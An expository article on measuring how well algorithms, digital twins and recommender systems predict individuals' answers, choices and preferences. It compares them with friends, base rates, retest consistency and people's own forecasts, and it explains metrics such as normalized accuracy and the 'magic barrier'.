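# How well algorithms predict individuals' judgments and preferences, compared with the people themselves

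## What is claimed, and what a fair test needs

Predicting an individual means saying what one particular person is like, what she will answer or choose, or what she would want. Friends and relatives do this all the time, and so does the person herself when she fills in a questionnaire or promises to be at the gym on Monday. Statistical models use data such as the behavior of similar people, the pages she has liked or the things she bought last year. The newest kind of predictor is the digital twin, a language model given one real person's data and instructed to answer as that person would.

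People often claim that such models can predict a person better than her friends or spouse can, or even better than she can herself. Psychologists first asked this question about people, without models. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Simine Vazire asked, "When do people know themselves better than others know them?" She remarked that self-knowledge is hard to evaluate without a comparison point, and used the judgments of friends and family as hers. Evaluating a model also requires a comparison point, and the claim changes a good deal depending on which one is chosen.

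### Five versions of the claim

The versions differ in whom the model has to beat.

- A stranger. Rau, Grosz and Back (2025), in *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions*, describe a phone game that sets up this rival: players watch a video of about 30 seconds and then guess how the person in it answered five questions. Beating such players is a modest feat, given how little they have to go on.
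- Friends. Here it matters which friends. Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, recruited each participant's closest friends and relatives, because with anyone less close there might still be somebody who knew the person better.
- A spouse, or whichever relative knows the person best. In medicine this rival has a formal role as the surrogate, who makes decisions for a patient who cannot.
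- The person's own forecast of what she will do.
- The person's earlier answers. People who answer the same question twice do not always answer it the same way, and a model might match the second answer more often than the first answer does.

These are not in order of difficulty. *Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) proposed the self–other knowledge asymmetry model, which predicts that people judge their own less visible traits, such as neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood), more accurately than others do, while others are more accurate on traits where a high score is flattering. If that is right, an algorithm that beats a friend at guessing neuroticism, or beats the person on a flattering trait, has beaten the weaker human judge.

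Designers of AI products tend to be interested in a variant of the fourth version, in which the rival is the person's own account of her preferences. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compares what users say makes them want drafting help with what they choose in a series of described situations. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people choose between lotteries and also write a prompt stating their preferences. An AI agent then chooses for them between new lotteries, using either their earlier choices or their prompt.

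The claim matters because an assistant that could predict its user's wishes better than she states them would have a reason to act on the prediction. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* promises everyone an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* contrasts helpfulness with "naive instruction-following", but also insists that users can decide what is good for them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the theoretical argument, showing that when a human is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers her underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows her literal orders. That advantage shrinks when the robot's model of the person is wrong, so the case for acting on predictions depends on how accurate such models are.

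### Target, criterion and the predictors that know nothing

Suppose Maria has just joined a gym, and someone wants to predict whether she will go at least twice next week. Whether she does is the target. Targets in this field also include trait scores, survey answers, choices and later satisfaction. Some targets cannot be observed directly. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), which concerns assistants that decide whether to step in unasked, treats the user's preferences as latent. These preferences differ between users, depend on context and may change as the user interacts with the assistant.

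The criterion is the record that counts as the right answer when scoring a prediction. For Maria, it could be the gym's door log or what she tells an interviewer on Sunday. If the two records disagree, whether a prediction is right can depend on which one is used.

The base rate is the share of people in a relevant group who do the thing being predicted. If 30 percent of new members go twice in a given week, then 30 percent is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that Maria will, even if we know nothing else about her. The modal answer is the most common answer to a question in a sample, used as a prediction for everyone. It can differ from what the base rate suggests. If most new members tell a researcher they will go twice, the modal answer is yes, even though most of them won't.

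A model has to outperform predictors like these to show that it captures something specific to Maria. Studies of language models have added a few more baselines. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had models fill in a personality questionnaire from a person's social-media posts, and compared the results with the population average, the midpoint of the scale and the same models' answers without the posts. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, compared models given a person's answers to over 500 questions with models given 14 demographic facts and with a model given the same prompt for everybody. A model that only matches these baselines may still be useful, for instance to a pollster, but it has not been shown to capture anything specific to the individual.

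### Who writes the answer key

Suppose a woman rates herself 5 out of 7 for sociability, and a researcher treats that rating as the truth. Her husband guesses 4 and a model predicts 5, so the model is more accurate than her husband. But the model can at best tie with the woman, because her own rating is the standard of accuracy.

The main problem in this subject is that when the criterion is the person's own report, a study can test whether an algorithm predicts better than friends do, but not whether it predicts better than the person does. Separating the person's prediction from the later report in time helps less than one might hope, because someone who uses the word "often" generously will do so in both, which inflates the match between them. Vazire and Mehl conclude that using self-reports of behavior as the criterion "unduly favors self-predictions". They add that the bias favors whichever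 perspective supplies the criterion, so using friends' ratings would favor friends.

The same bias can also help models, though less obviously. A model trained on thousands of self-ratings predicts how people describe themselves, including the effects of vanity and odd uses of words. A friend who fills in a questionnaire is normally trying to describe what the person is like. When accuracy is measured against self-ratings, the model has an advantage over the friend because it was trained on the same kind of rating.

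Not everyone accepts that self-report is a poor standard for scoring predictions. Vazire and Mehl quote an anonymous reviewer who held that "the best criterion for a target's personality is his or her self-ratings". For some questions this is surely right. Nobody knows better than Maria whether she feels lonely tonight or likes the soup. But anyone who takes this view has to give up the strongest version of the claim for those questions, because a model could then know nothing about them that she could not.

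The reviewer's position is harder to defend for broad traits, such as Rau and colleagues' example of being "active". To guess whether a man calls himself active, a judge has to estimate how active he is, how much activity he thinks the word requires, and how much he wants to look good. The last two matter less when the question is whether he gets out of bed as soon as the alarm rings. Rau and colleagues also include some questions that don't rely on self-report. To count as knowing the capital of Estonia, the man has to say "Tallinn", not just claim that he knows it.

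A test that the person can lose must score predictions against something other than her present opinion. The three main options each have a drawback.

Observed behavior is the cleanest standard of accuracy. Researchers have mostly collected it in laboratories, where people may be on their best behavior or do what they think the experimenter wants. Vazire and Mehl wanted a record that was independent of everyone's ratings and typical of ordinary life, so they had participants wear a small audio recorder for four days and measured how often various acts occurred in the recordings. Ability tests provide a similar standard. In *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018) gave teenagers performance tests of six abilities and compared both the teenagers' self-ratings and their peers' ratings with the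 results, so either set of ratings could prove less accurate.

Life outcomes such as dismissal, divorce or death are important and do not depend on anyone's opinion, but they also have many causes outside the person. A man may lose his job because the factory closed, so failing to predict the job loss does not necessarily mean misjudging him.

The last candidate is a later report, such as what she says about her marriage two years from now, or what she says about the holiday once she is back. She can predict this less well than the algorithm does, since people change and forecasts go wrong. But she still gives the report in her own vocabulary, with her own habits of using it, so this is the weakest of the three as a test of whether she knows herself.

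### Two scores that can disagree

Once there is a criterion, someone has to turn hits and misses into a number. Studies of digital twins rely mainly on two such numbers, and Peng and colleagues define both. The first is average accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute difference between prediction and answer ÷ range of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, the range is 6. A prediction of 6 for someone who answered 5 is off by 1, so it scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

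The second is the correlation across people. For a single question, it measures whether the people who answered higher than others also received higher predictions. It is 1 when predictions and answers rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises. The calculation first subtracts the average from each set of numbers, so predicting too high by the same amount for everyone does not lower the correlation.

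To see how much the two can differ, suppose five people rate the statements "I would hand in a lost wallet" and "I would enjoy a holiday alone" from 1 to 7. Predictor A predicts the same pair of ratings for everyone. Predictor B gets all the differences between people right but is off by 3 on every rating.

| Person | Wallet: answer | A | B | Holiday: answer | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
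| Ana | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Chloe | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Dev | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Eva | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Average accuracy | | 0.93 | 0.50 | | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Correlation across people | | none | 1.00 | | none | 1.00 |

Predictor A, which gives everyone the modal answer to each question, has an accuracy of 0.93. Its correlation is undefined, because the formula divides by the spread of the predictions, which is zero. Its errors fall on the people who differ from the rest, Ana and Eva for the wallet and Ben and Chloe for the holiday. Even predicting 4 for every answer guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.5, because no prediction can be off by more than 3. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know how a predictor without personal data scores on the same questions.

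A fair test needs to measure accuracy as well as correlation. Predictor B has a perfect correlation, but it predicts a 6 for Ben, who answered 3, so an assistant that relied on it would book him a holiday alone. Di Cursi and colleagues prefer error to correlation for a different reason. On a short scale where most people score near the middle, correlations can look poor even when the errors are small. To address the weakness of averages, they report the error separately for the lowest quarter of true scores, the middle half and the highest quarter. A predictor that gives everyone the same answer usually has larger errors in the lowest and highest quarters.

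Readers can easily mistake a second kind of correlation for the first. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, call it the profile correlation. It measures, for one person at a time, whether the questions she rated high also have high predictions. All five people in the table rate the wallet above the holiday, and Predictor A predicts that order, so its profile correlation is 1 for each of them. (With only two questions it has to be 1 or −1, so the example exaggerates.) With a hundred questions, predicting the average answers for everyone still produces a high profile correlation, though not a perfect one, because some statements are popular with nearly everyone. Peng and colleagues therefore warn against comparing their correlations, which are calculated across people, with those of an earlier twin study that calculated them across questions.

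With yes-or-no targets, accuracy is the share of correct predictions, and it can mislead in the same way. If 90 of 100 patients would accept a treatment, predicting "accept" for everyone is right 90 times but misses all ten refusers. Another predictor might identify six of the refusers but wrongly mark eight willing patients as unwilling, making it right 88 times. This second predictor is less accurate, but it is the only one that gives any information about which patients would refuse.

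Neither score can realistically reach 1 when the criterion is a survey answer, because people do not always give the same answer when asked again. Many studies judge a model against people's retest agreement, which is how closely their repeated answers match.

The table below lists the main predictors and what each is usually compared with. The last column is the one to check first when somebody claims that a model knows people better than they know themselves.

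| Predictor | What goes in | Usual rival | Usual criterion | Can the person lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often similar people do it | Her own forecast | What she later did | Yes |
| Model of digital traces | Likes, posts, other online records | Friends, spouse, her self-rating | Her questionnaire score; sometimes behavior or a life outcome | Only on behavior or an outcome |
| Digital twin | An interview or earlier survey answers | Her own earlier answers; the same model without her data | Her answers to further questions | Only by failing to repeat herself |
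| Choice model | Past choices | Her stated preferences; the most popular option | Her next choice | Yes |
| Treatment-preference predictor | Patient characteristics, stated values | A surrogate | The treatment she says she would want | No |
| Personalized reward model, which scores AI responses for one user | Her past ratings of responses | A reward model built for users in general | Her ratings of other responses | Only by rating inconsistently |

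## How consistent people are with themselves

Suppose a woman takes the same survey twice, two weeks apart, and matches only 80 percent of her first answers the second time. If a digital twin matches 70 percent of those first answers, it seems unfair to count all of its misses against it.

It therefore makes sense to compare the twin's score with her retest agreement, but the retest figure is easy to misuse. Dividing a predictor's score by it can make the predictor look far more tailored to the individual than it is, and treating it as the highest possible score understates how well a predictor could do.

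### Running a retest

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults at length and had them complete several surveys, economic games with real money and a few experiments. About two weeks later, the same people repeated everything except the interview. Park and colleagues scored both the second answers and the AI simulations' predictions against the first answers.

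The interval between tests is a compromise, because people may remember their answers after a day, and some will have changed their minds after two years. Park and colleagues judged two weeks short enough that few attitudes should change. On most of the questions they could check, people were more consistent over the two weeks than earlier estimates from interviews two years apart would suggest, so the benchmark was at least not an easy one. Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of some 2,000 Americans who answered more than 500 questions each, includes a retest on 88 questions. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) gives the median interval for that retest as about four weeks.

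### Dividing by the retest

The usual way to use the retest is to calculate normalized accuracy:

normalized accuracy = accuracy ÷ retest agreement

The twin in the opening example has a normalized accuracy of 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5 percent. This is close to a real result. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, report that the baseline twins built from Twin-2K-500 were 71.7 percent accurate, which is about 87.7 percent of the retest benchmark. (Ahn and colleagues use "normalized accuracy" for something else, namely 100 minus the average error on a scale from 0 to 100, with no retest involved.)

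The 87.5 percent figure does not mean that the twin knows seven-eighths of what there is to know about her. To see why, suppose a model predicts people's answers to two surveys, one on divisive political questions and the other on matters on which most people agree, such as whether parents should read to their children. People repeat 80 percent of their answers on both surveys.

| | Divisive survey | Agreeable survey |
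|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the modal answer | 40% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the model | 60% | 72% |
| Retest agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Normalized accuracy of the modal answer | 50% | 87.5% |
| Normalized accuracy of the model | 75% | 90% |
| Share of the gap the model closes | 50% | 20% |

The model has higher normalized accuracy on the agreeable survey, but giving the modal answer to every question, with no information about the individuals, would already score 87.5 percent there. The model improves on the modal answer's accuracy by only two points on that survey, compared with twenty on the divisive one. These numbers are invented, but the same problem occurs in real data. In Park and colleagues' data from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the modal answer was right 59.3 percent of the time and retest agreement was 79.5 percent, so predicting the modal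 answer for everyone gives a normalized accuracy of 75 percent.

The last row of the table uses a better measure, which starts counting at the modal answer instead of at zero:

share of gap closed = (accuracy − modal-answer accuracy) ÷ (retest agreement − modal-answer accuracy)

On this measure, always predicting the most common answer scores 0 percent, and a model that matches people as well as they match themselves scores 100 percent. A model that does worse than the most common answer scores below zero.

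The measure is unreliable when the gap is small. If the modal answer is right 78 percent of the time and retest agreement is 80 percent, one extra point of accuracy closes half the gap. There may also be no gap to close. Suppose every member of a group says yes to a question with probability 0.8 each time they are asked. Predicting "yes" for everyone is right 80 percent of the time, but the members repeat their own answers only 68 percent of the time. The prediction therefore has a normalized accuracy of 118 percent, even though it uses no information about individual members.

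### Why the retest is a benchmark and not a ceiling

That result looks like a paradox, but it takes one line of arithmetic. Consider one member of the group, who chooses option A with probability 0.8 and option B with probability 0.2, independently each time. She repeats herself if she chooses A twice or B twice:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

If a person chooses A 80 percent of the time, an algorithm that always predicts A will be right 80 percent of the time. Her own earlier answer is a less accurate predictor because it is B one time in five, and after answering B she usually chooses A the next time.

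More generally, if she chooses her favorite of two options with probability p, then always predicting the favorite is more accurate than relying on her earlier answer by (1 − p)(2p − 1). The advantage is largest at p = 0.75, at 12.5 percentage points. It falls to zero at p = 1, where she always repeats herself, and at p = 0.5, where her choice is random.

How far a predictor could rise above retest agreement depends on how the inconsistency is spread across people. Suppose that retest agreement on a yes-or-no question is 80 percent. If everyone wavers equally, each person gives their favorite answer about 89 percent of the time, and a predictor that knew everyone's favorite would be right equally often. If instead 60 percent of people never waver and the other 40 percent answer at random, as if tossing a coin, the best possible predictor would be right about all of the first group and half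 of the second. That makes 80 percent, so retest agreement would be the ceiling. Two rounds of answers can look exactly the same in both cases, so it takes more rounds to tell them apart.

A similar result holds for numerical scores. Suppose that each score is the sum of a stable part, which is the same on both occasions, and noise, which is fresh each time. Reliability is the share of the variance between people that comes from the stable part. On these assumptions it equals the correlation between people's first and second scores. So if reliability is 0.61, an earlier score correlates 0.61 with a later one. A predictor that knew the stable part exactly would do better:

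√0.61 = 0.78

It does better than an earlier score because it contains no noise, so the only noise in the comparison comes from the later score.

The figure of 0.61 is realistic, since Ahn and colleagues estimate that in Twin-2K-500, 61.2 percent of the variance in how far people's answers lie from the item mean is stable. They treat this share as the most any predictor could explain, provided the noise is unrelated to the predictions.

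The average of a person's earlier answers predicts her next answer better than a single earlier answer does, because averaging removes some of the noise. If a woman answered the same question on four occasions, the average would correlate 0.73 with her fifth answer, and with more occasions the correlation would approach 0.78. A model fitted to hundreds of her answers to related questions may benefit in the same way. So an algorithm that matches someone's answers better than her own earlier answers do hasn't necessarily found something hidden from her. It may only have a less noisy estimate of what she usually says.

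Some researchers adjust for noise by dividing a predictor's correlation with people's answers by the square root of those answers' reliability. A perfect predictor of the stable part of the answers would then score 1 instead of 0.78. Park and colleagues report correlations adjusted this way, and for some of their twins they also adjust for inconsistency in the language model's answers.

This assumes that the noise in people's answers is independent each time. If people remember their first answers and simply repeat them, some of the noise repeats too. Retest agreement may then be higher than any predictor could reach without access to the first answers, so it can overestimate the limit on prediction as well as underestimate it.

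### Ratings of the same film

Recommender systems predict how a user would rate a film or a product. Designers train and test these systems on users' ratings, so they have long faced the problem that a user may not give the same item the same rating twice.

People often rate the same thing differently when asked again. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, had people rate film trailers several times. Only 35 percent rated consistently, about half used two different ratings, and 15 percent used three or more. *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017) reports even less consistency among people who rated trailers, with 27 percent giving constant ratings and 49 percent giving three or more different ones. Neither set of figures directly measures how often two ratings by the same person agree, because each additional rating is another chance to deviate.

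People in this field call the lowest error that any recommender can expect the "magic barrier". *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* describes a user study on a commercial film-recommendation site that set out to estimate it. Jasberg and Sizov show how to calculate it when the measure of error is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. They treat each rating as a draw from the user's own distribution for that film. The best recommender predicts the mean of this distribution, but it still makes errors, because the actual ratings scatter around the mean. If σ is the standard deviation of a user's ratings of one film, then on average

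magic barrier ≈ √(average of σ² over all pairs of user and film)

If σ is half a star for everyone, the barrier is also half a star. Using a person's earlier rating to predict her later one gives an error of √2 × 0.5, or about 0.71 stars, because both ratings are noisy. Her earlier rating therefore predicts her later rating less accurately than the best possible recommender would, for the same reason as in the survey examples.

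This barrier is an average, so a system's error on any one set of ratings can fall above or below it by chance. Jasberg and Sizov scored three artificial recommenders on repeated ratings by the same users, and the best possible recommender did not always score best. When systems' errors are near the barrier, a small lead over a competitor may disappear in another round of ratings.

### Who should get the kidney

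People might be more consistent about serious matters than about trailers. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking volunteers which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as how many years of life they stood to gain and how many years they had already waited. Volunteers answered 60 of these questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared repeatedly. To make the repeats harder to recognize, the researchers swapped the patients' positions on the screen and shuffled the order of the facts about them.

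In the larger of two studies, which analyzed 52 people's answers, how stable those answers were depended heavily on which two patients people were choosing between. Answers were about 99 percent stable when nearly everyone favored the same patient. On the three contested pairs, average stability was between 86 and 88 percent, and individuals ranged from 50 to 100 percent. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

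These figures look better than those from survey retests, but they measure something different. Stability here is the share of presentations in which a person chose the patient she chose more often, so it corresponds to the 80 percent in the earlier example, not the 68. If a person's stability is 86 percent, two of her answers to the same question would match only about 76 percent of the time. Even a person who chose by tossing a coin in each of ten sessions would score 62 percent on average, because one patient would usually come up more often by chance.

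The reversals seem better explained by close decisions than by carelessness. On the contested pairs, people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. They also had to confirm each choice before moving on, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2 percent of cases. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact about the patients, and used those weights to calculate how far apart that person would rate the two patients. The closer the patients were, the less stable the person's choices (the correlation between distance and stability was 0.43 on the contested pairs).

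This makes a person's values harder to model, because the close calls that are most informative about where she draws the line are also the questions on which she is least likely to repeat her answer. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, she may also be indifferent between the two patients, in which case her method of deciding could be stable even though her choices vary. A wrong prediction would then matter little to her, but a great deal to the patients if the choice were real.

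Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and checked how often the models agreed across all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person in different sessions agreed on 80 percent of pairs on average, and models of different people agreed on 73 percent. This comparison understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people used all of their sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each and so contained more estimation error. Models fitted in the same way to an artificial decision-maker that always followed fixed rules agreed with each other on only 89 percent of pairs. The drop from 89 to 80 percent is therefore a better estimate of how much people's inconsistency lowered the agreement.

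*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by many of the same researchers, produced similar results. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, participants departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the pair. They did so more often when some facts favored one option and some the other. Inconsistent people were also harder to predict. Models trained on each participant's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent.

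Most AI researchers who collect moral preferences ask each question only once, so they never learn how often their participants would answer the same question differently. The same problem would arise when people choose the better of two AI responses to train a reward model. If they see each pair only once, no one can tell how many of the model's errors are due to the inconsistency of the people choosing.

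### Noise, changes of mind and wording

Suppose a man says in May that patient A should get the kidney, and in June that patient B should. He may have no firm view and have answered differently by chance, or he may have thought about it in between and changed his mind. A retest with only two rounds shows that his answer changed, but not why.

The difference matters for judging a predictor because no predictor can anticipate pure chance, but a change of mind may have causes that a good model could detect, such as a friend's illness. An assistant should follow the June answer if he has changed his mind, but should give it no more weight than the May answer if his view is the same and the answers differ only by chance.

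Further rounds help distinguish noise from drift in people's views. If the inconsistency is pure noise, answers a week apart should agree as often as answers a day apart, whereas drift should make agreement fall as the interval grows. Keswani and colleagues compared models fitted to different sessions and found that agreement fell slightly with elapsed time (the correlation was −0.12), so there seems to have been some drift even within two weeks.

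The inconsistency was more common on difficult questions, but this doesn't show, as they argue, that it can't be just random noise. Someone whose values never change but who makes small random errors in weighing up the patients will also reverse herself more often when the patients are nearly equal.

Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They might have been getting tired, which would be a reason to discount their later choices, or working out what they really cared about, which would be a reason to prefer them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

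An ordinary retest can't detect sensitivity to wording or layout, because it presents the question the same way both times. The kidney studies are a partial exception, since the researchers rearranged the screen between repeats. Some of the reversals may therefore be due to the order in which people read the facts, but the published figures don't separate these from other inconsistency.

A diner who always orders the first dish on the menu would show 100 percent retest agreement if he got the same menu every week. A model trained on his past orders would also predict his choices perfectly, until the restaurant changed the order of the dishes.

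## People's forecasts of their own behavior against base rates

If a woman says she will go to the gym and then stays at home, her forecast was wrong, even if she meant it. The simplest predictor that might have done better is the base rate, which doesn't depend on her plans.

Base rates often predict people's behavior more accurately than their own forecasts do, mainly because people overestimate how often they will do what they intend. But people know things about themselves that base rates leave out, and how much that knowledge helps depends on how the forecasts are scored.

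### Daffodils, votes and a game of trust

Most people think they are more likely than their peers to act generously. They cannot all be right, since their peers think the same. Their view of their peers may be too cynical, or their view of themselves may be too flattering. To find out which, Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked people whether they and their peers would act generously, then counted how many did.

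*The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) reports results for three behaviors. In the first study, students said whether they would buy a daffodil in an upcoming charity drive. In the second, people played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate with or betray a partner. The third took place before an American presidential election, and students forecast a peer's behavior after reading a few facts about that person, such as their interest in the election.

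| Act | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for peers | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in the game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting | 90% | 67% | 61% |

People's forecasts were too generous about both themselves and their peers, but the error was much larger for themselves, at 23 to 40 percentage points compared with 3 to 13 for peers.

In some of these studies, one group forecasts its own behavior and a similar group faces the real situation. This design can show that people overestimate how many of them will act, but not whether the individuals who predict they will act are the ones who do.

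### How many, and which ones

Suppose 100 people say whether they will give blood next month, and 30 of them do.

| | Gave blood | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they would | 29 | 51 | 80 |
| Said they would not | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The forecasts are right 48 percent of the time, for 29 of the people who said they would give blood and 19 of those who said they would not. Predicting that nobody will give blood is right 70 percent of the time. The forecasts still help identify likely donors, because 36 percent of the people who said yes gave blood, compared with 5 percent of those who said no. A clinic should therefore use the base rate, not the forecasts, to decide how many beds to prepare, but it should use the forecasts to decide which donors to expect.

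Psychologists use "bias" for the error in the predicted total and "discrimination" for the ability to tell who will act from who won't. The forecasts in the example have a bias of 50 points (80 predicted, 30 observed) but some discrimination. The base rate has no bias, but it also has no discrimination because it gives everyone the same chance. In a second paper, *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (2006), Epley and Dunning concluded that self-knowledge improves discrimination but makes bias worse.

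Something very like the invented example happened in New Jersey. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, matched telephone surveys with official records of who voted. In the days before the state's 2009 election, callers asked registered voters whether they planned to vote. Of the 8,798 who said yes, 45.8 percent voted, and of the 3,149 who said no, 29.3 percent did. That makes the answers right 52 percent of the time, whereas "nobody will vote" would have been right for 59 percent of the same people. (The callers had a list of Black and Hispanic citizens who had voted in 2008 but not in 2006, so these were people whose turnout was unusually hard to guess.)

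Yes-or-no questions may make people look worse at predicting their own behavior than they are, because someone who thinks she has a 60 percent chance of voting can only say yes. In *On the psychology of self-prediction*, Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014) asked for percentages instead. In one study, they stopped shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or gardening project and asked how likely they were to finish it within 30 days. In another, they telephoned residents of a Canadian region and asked about a household project or leisure activity that they hadn't started but hoped to complete within three months. They later reached 130 of the shoppers and 266 of the residents to ask whether they had finished.

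The shoppers put their chance of finishing at 92 percent on average, and 75 percent of them finished. The residents put theirs at 67 percent, and only 31 percent finished. Both completion rates are self-reported, so the true bias may be larger.

To compare percentages with a base rate, we can score each forecast by its squared error. The outcome counts as 1 if the person finished and 0 if she didn't, so a forecast of 0.7 for a project she abandoned scores 0.49. The average squared error depends on four things:

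average squared error = bias² + (spread of forecasts)² + (spread of outcomes)² − 2 × correlation × spread of forecasts × spread of outcomes

Here "spread" means the standard deviation. Poon and colleagues publish all of these quantities, and for the telephone survey they give

0.36² + 0.29² + 0.46² − 2 × 0.29 × 0.29 × 0.46 ≈ 0.35

If the base rate is used as everyone's forecast, the terms for bias, spread of forecasts and correlation are all zero, so the mean squared error is just the variance of the outcomes, 0.46², or 0.21.

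| Average squared error (lower is better) | Hardware store | Telephone survey |
|---|---|---|
| People's own forecasts | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| The base rate for everyone | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 50 percent for everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| People's own forecasts, after the best straight-line correction | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The residents' forecasts were less accurate than answering "50 percent" every time would have been. The shoppers, who had already bought their supplies, were about as accurate as the base rate. The last row shows how accurate people's forecasts were after statistical adjustments removed the bias and moderated the extreme forecasts. In both studies, the adjusted forecasts were slightly more accurate than the base rate.

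This comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because it uses a base rate that nobody knew until the study was over. A real forecaster would have to estimate it from similar people and projects, and it isn't obvious which ones count as similar. Someone who used the shoppers' completion rate to predict the residents' would have been badly wrong.

### Rivals who know something about the person

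Other people can also distinguish those who will do something from those who won't, if they have some information about each person. In one of Dunning's voting studies, peers received five facts about somebody's view of the coming election. Their forecasts correlated 0.48 with whether that person voted, compared with 0.51 for people's own forecasts. The advantage in making this distinction that Epley and Dunning credited to self-knowledge had nearly vanished, which suggests that the five facts covered most of what these people knew about their own chances of voting.

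In *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction*, Helzer and Dunning (2012) found that people's forecasts of their own exam scores and performance on a laboratory task correlated with the results as well as their peers' forecasts did. But the peers were less overoptimistic, so their forecasts were closer to the actual scores.

People who know someone well can make more accurate predictions about her than she does. Dunning cites a 1999 study by MacDonald and Ross, in which roommates and parents were more accurate than college students at predicting how long the students' romances would last. He also cites studies in which supervisors and peers predicted surgical residents' final exam results better than the residents did, and peers were better than naval officers at predicting which officers would win early promotion. The promotion result is weaker evidence about self-knowledge,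 since an officer's reputation probably influences both his promotion and his peers' ratings.

All these forecasts concern a single event or score. Vazire and Mehl instead compared ratings of people's behavior with four days of audio recordings of them, and found that close friends and relatives were as accurate on average as the people themselves. Both groups were much more accurate about some behaviors than others. Each often predicted behavior that the other missed, so combining their ratings would be more accurate than using the person's own rating alone.

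In the earlier research that Vazire and Mehl review, whether people predict their own behavior better than others do depends heavily on the outcome being predicted and how it is measured. In one laboratory study, strangers who had barely met a person predicted that person's extraverted behavior better than the person did, with correlations of 0.65 for the strangers and 0.39 for the self-predictions. In another study, people predicted everyday events, such as forgetting an appointment or telling a joke that fell flat, more accurately than those close to them did, but the outcomes were the people's own reports six months later. Among patients with heart failure, a spouse's rating of how well the patient could cope helped predict survival over four years, even after researchers accounted for the patient's own rating.

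Gilbert and colleagues found in 2009 that another person's report of an experience predicted how much someone would enjoy it more accurately than her own forecast did, even though only she could say afterwards how much she had enjoyed it. The other person knew nothing about her that she didn't know, but had already had the experience, so the report was a base rate with a sample of one.

### A person's own record

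A person's past behavior usually predicts their future behavior better than the behavior of similar people does, and most algorithms use it. Rogers and Aida compared past voting with stated intentions as predictors of turnout in three American elections. They measured how much of the variation in turnout each explained in statistical models that also included age and gender. They also looked at people whose stated intentions conflicted with their voting records.

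| | 2008 presidential | 2009 New Jersey | 2011 Wisconsin recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by stated intention | 4.0% | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Variation explained by past voting | 10.8% | 5.5% | 18.1% |
| Variation explained by both | 12.3% | 6.9% | 22.1% |
| Turnout of people who said yes but had voted in neither of two earlier elections | 65% | 40% | 56% |
| Turnout of people who said no but had voted in both | 76% | 66% | 82% |

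Habitual voters who said they would not vote turned out more often than habitual nonvoters who said they would. This happened in all three elections, although only 70 to 122 people in each election had voted twice before and said they would not vote. Asking people still helped somewhat, because their intentions and voting records together explained turnout better than the records alone.

In the 2008 surveys, more than half of those who said they would not vote did vote, so self-flattery does not seem to explain all the errors in people's forecasts. Rogers and Aida suggest that some people may have said no to end the call or to show their disgust with politics. Others may not have foreseen that friends and campaign workers would persuade them to vote.

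### Why plans get too much weight

Helzer and Dunning found that people rely on different evidence when predicting themselves and others. When predicting their own exam score, they gave more weight to the score they were aiming for, while peers predicting the same score gave more weight to past results. The same participants rated past behavior as more informative when they were predicting somebody else, but considered aspirations more valuable when somebody else was predicting them.

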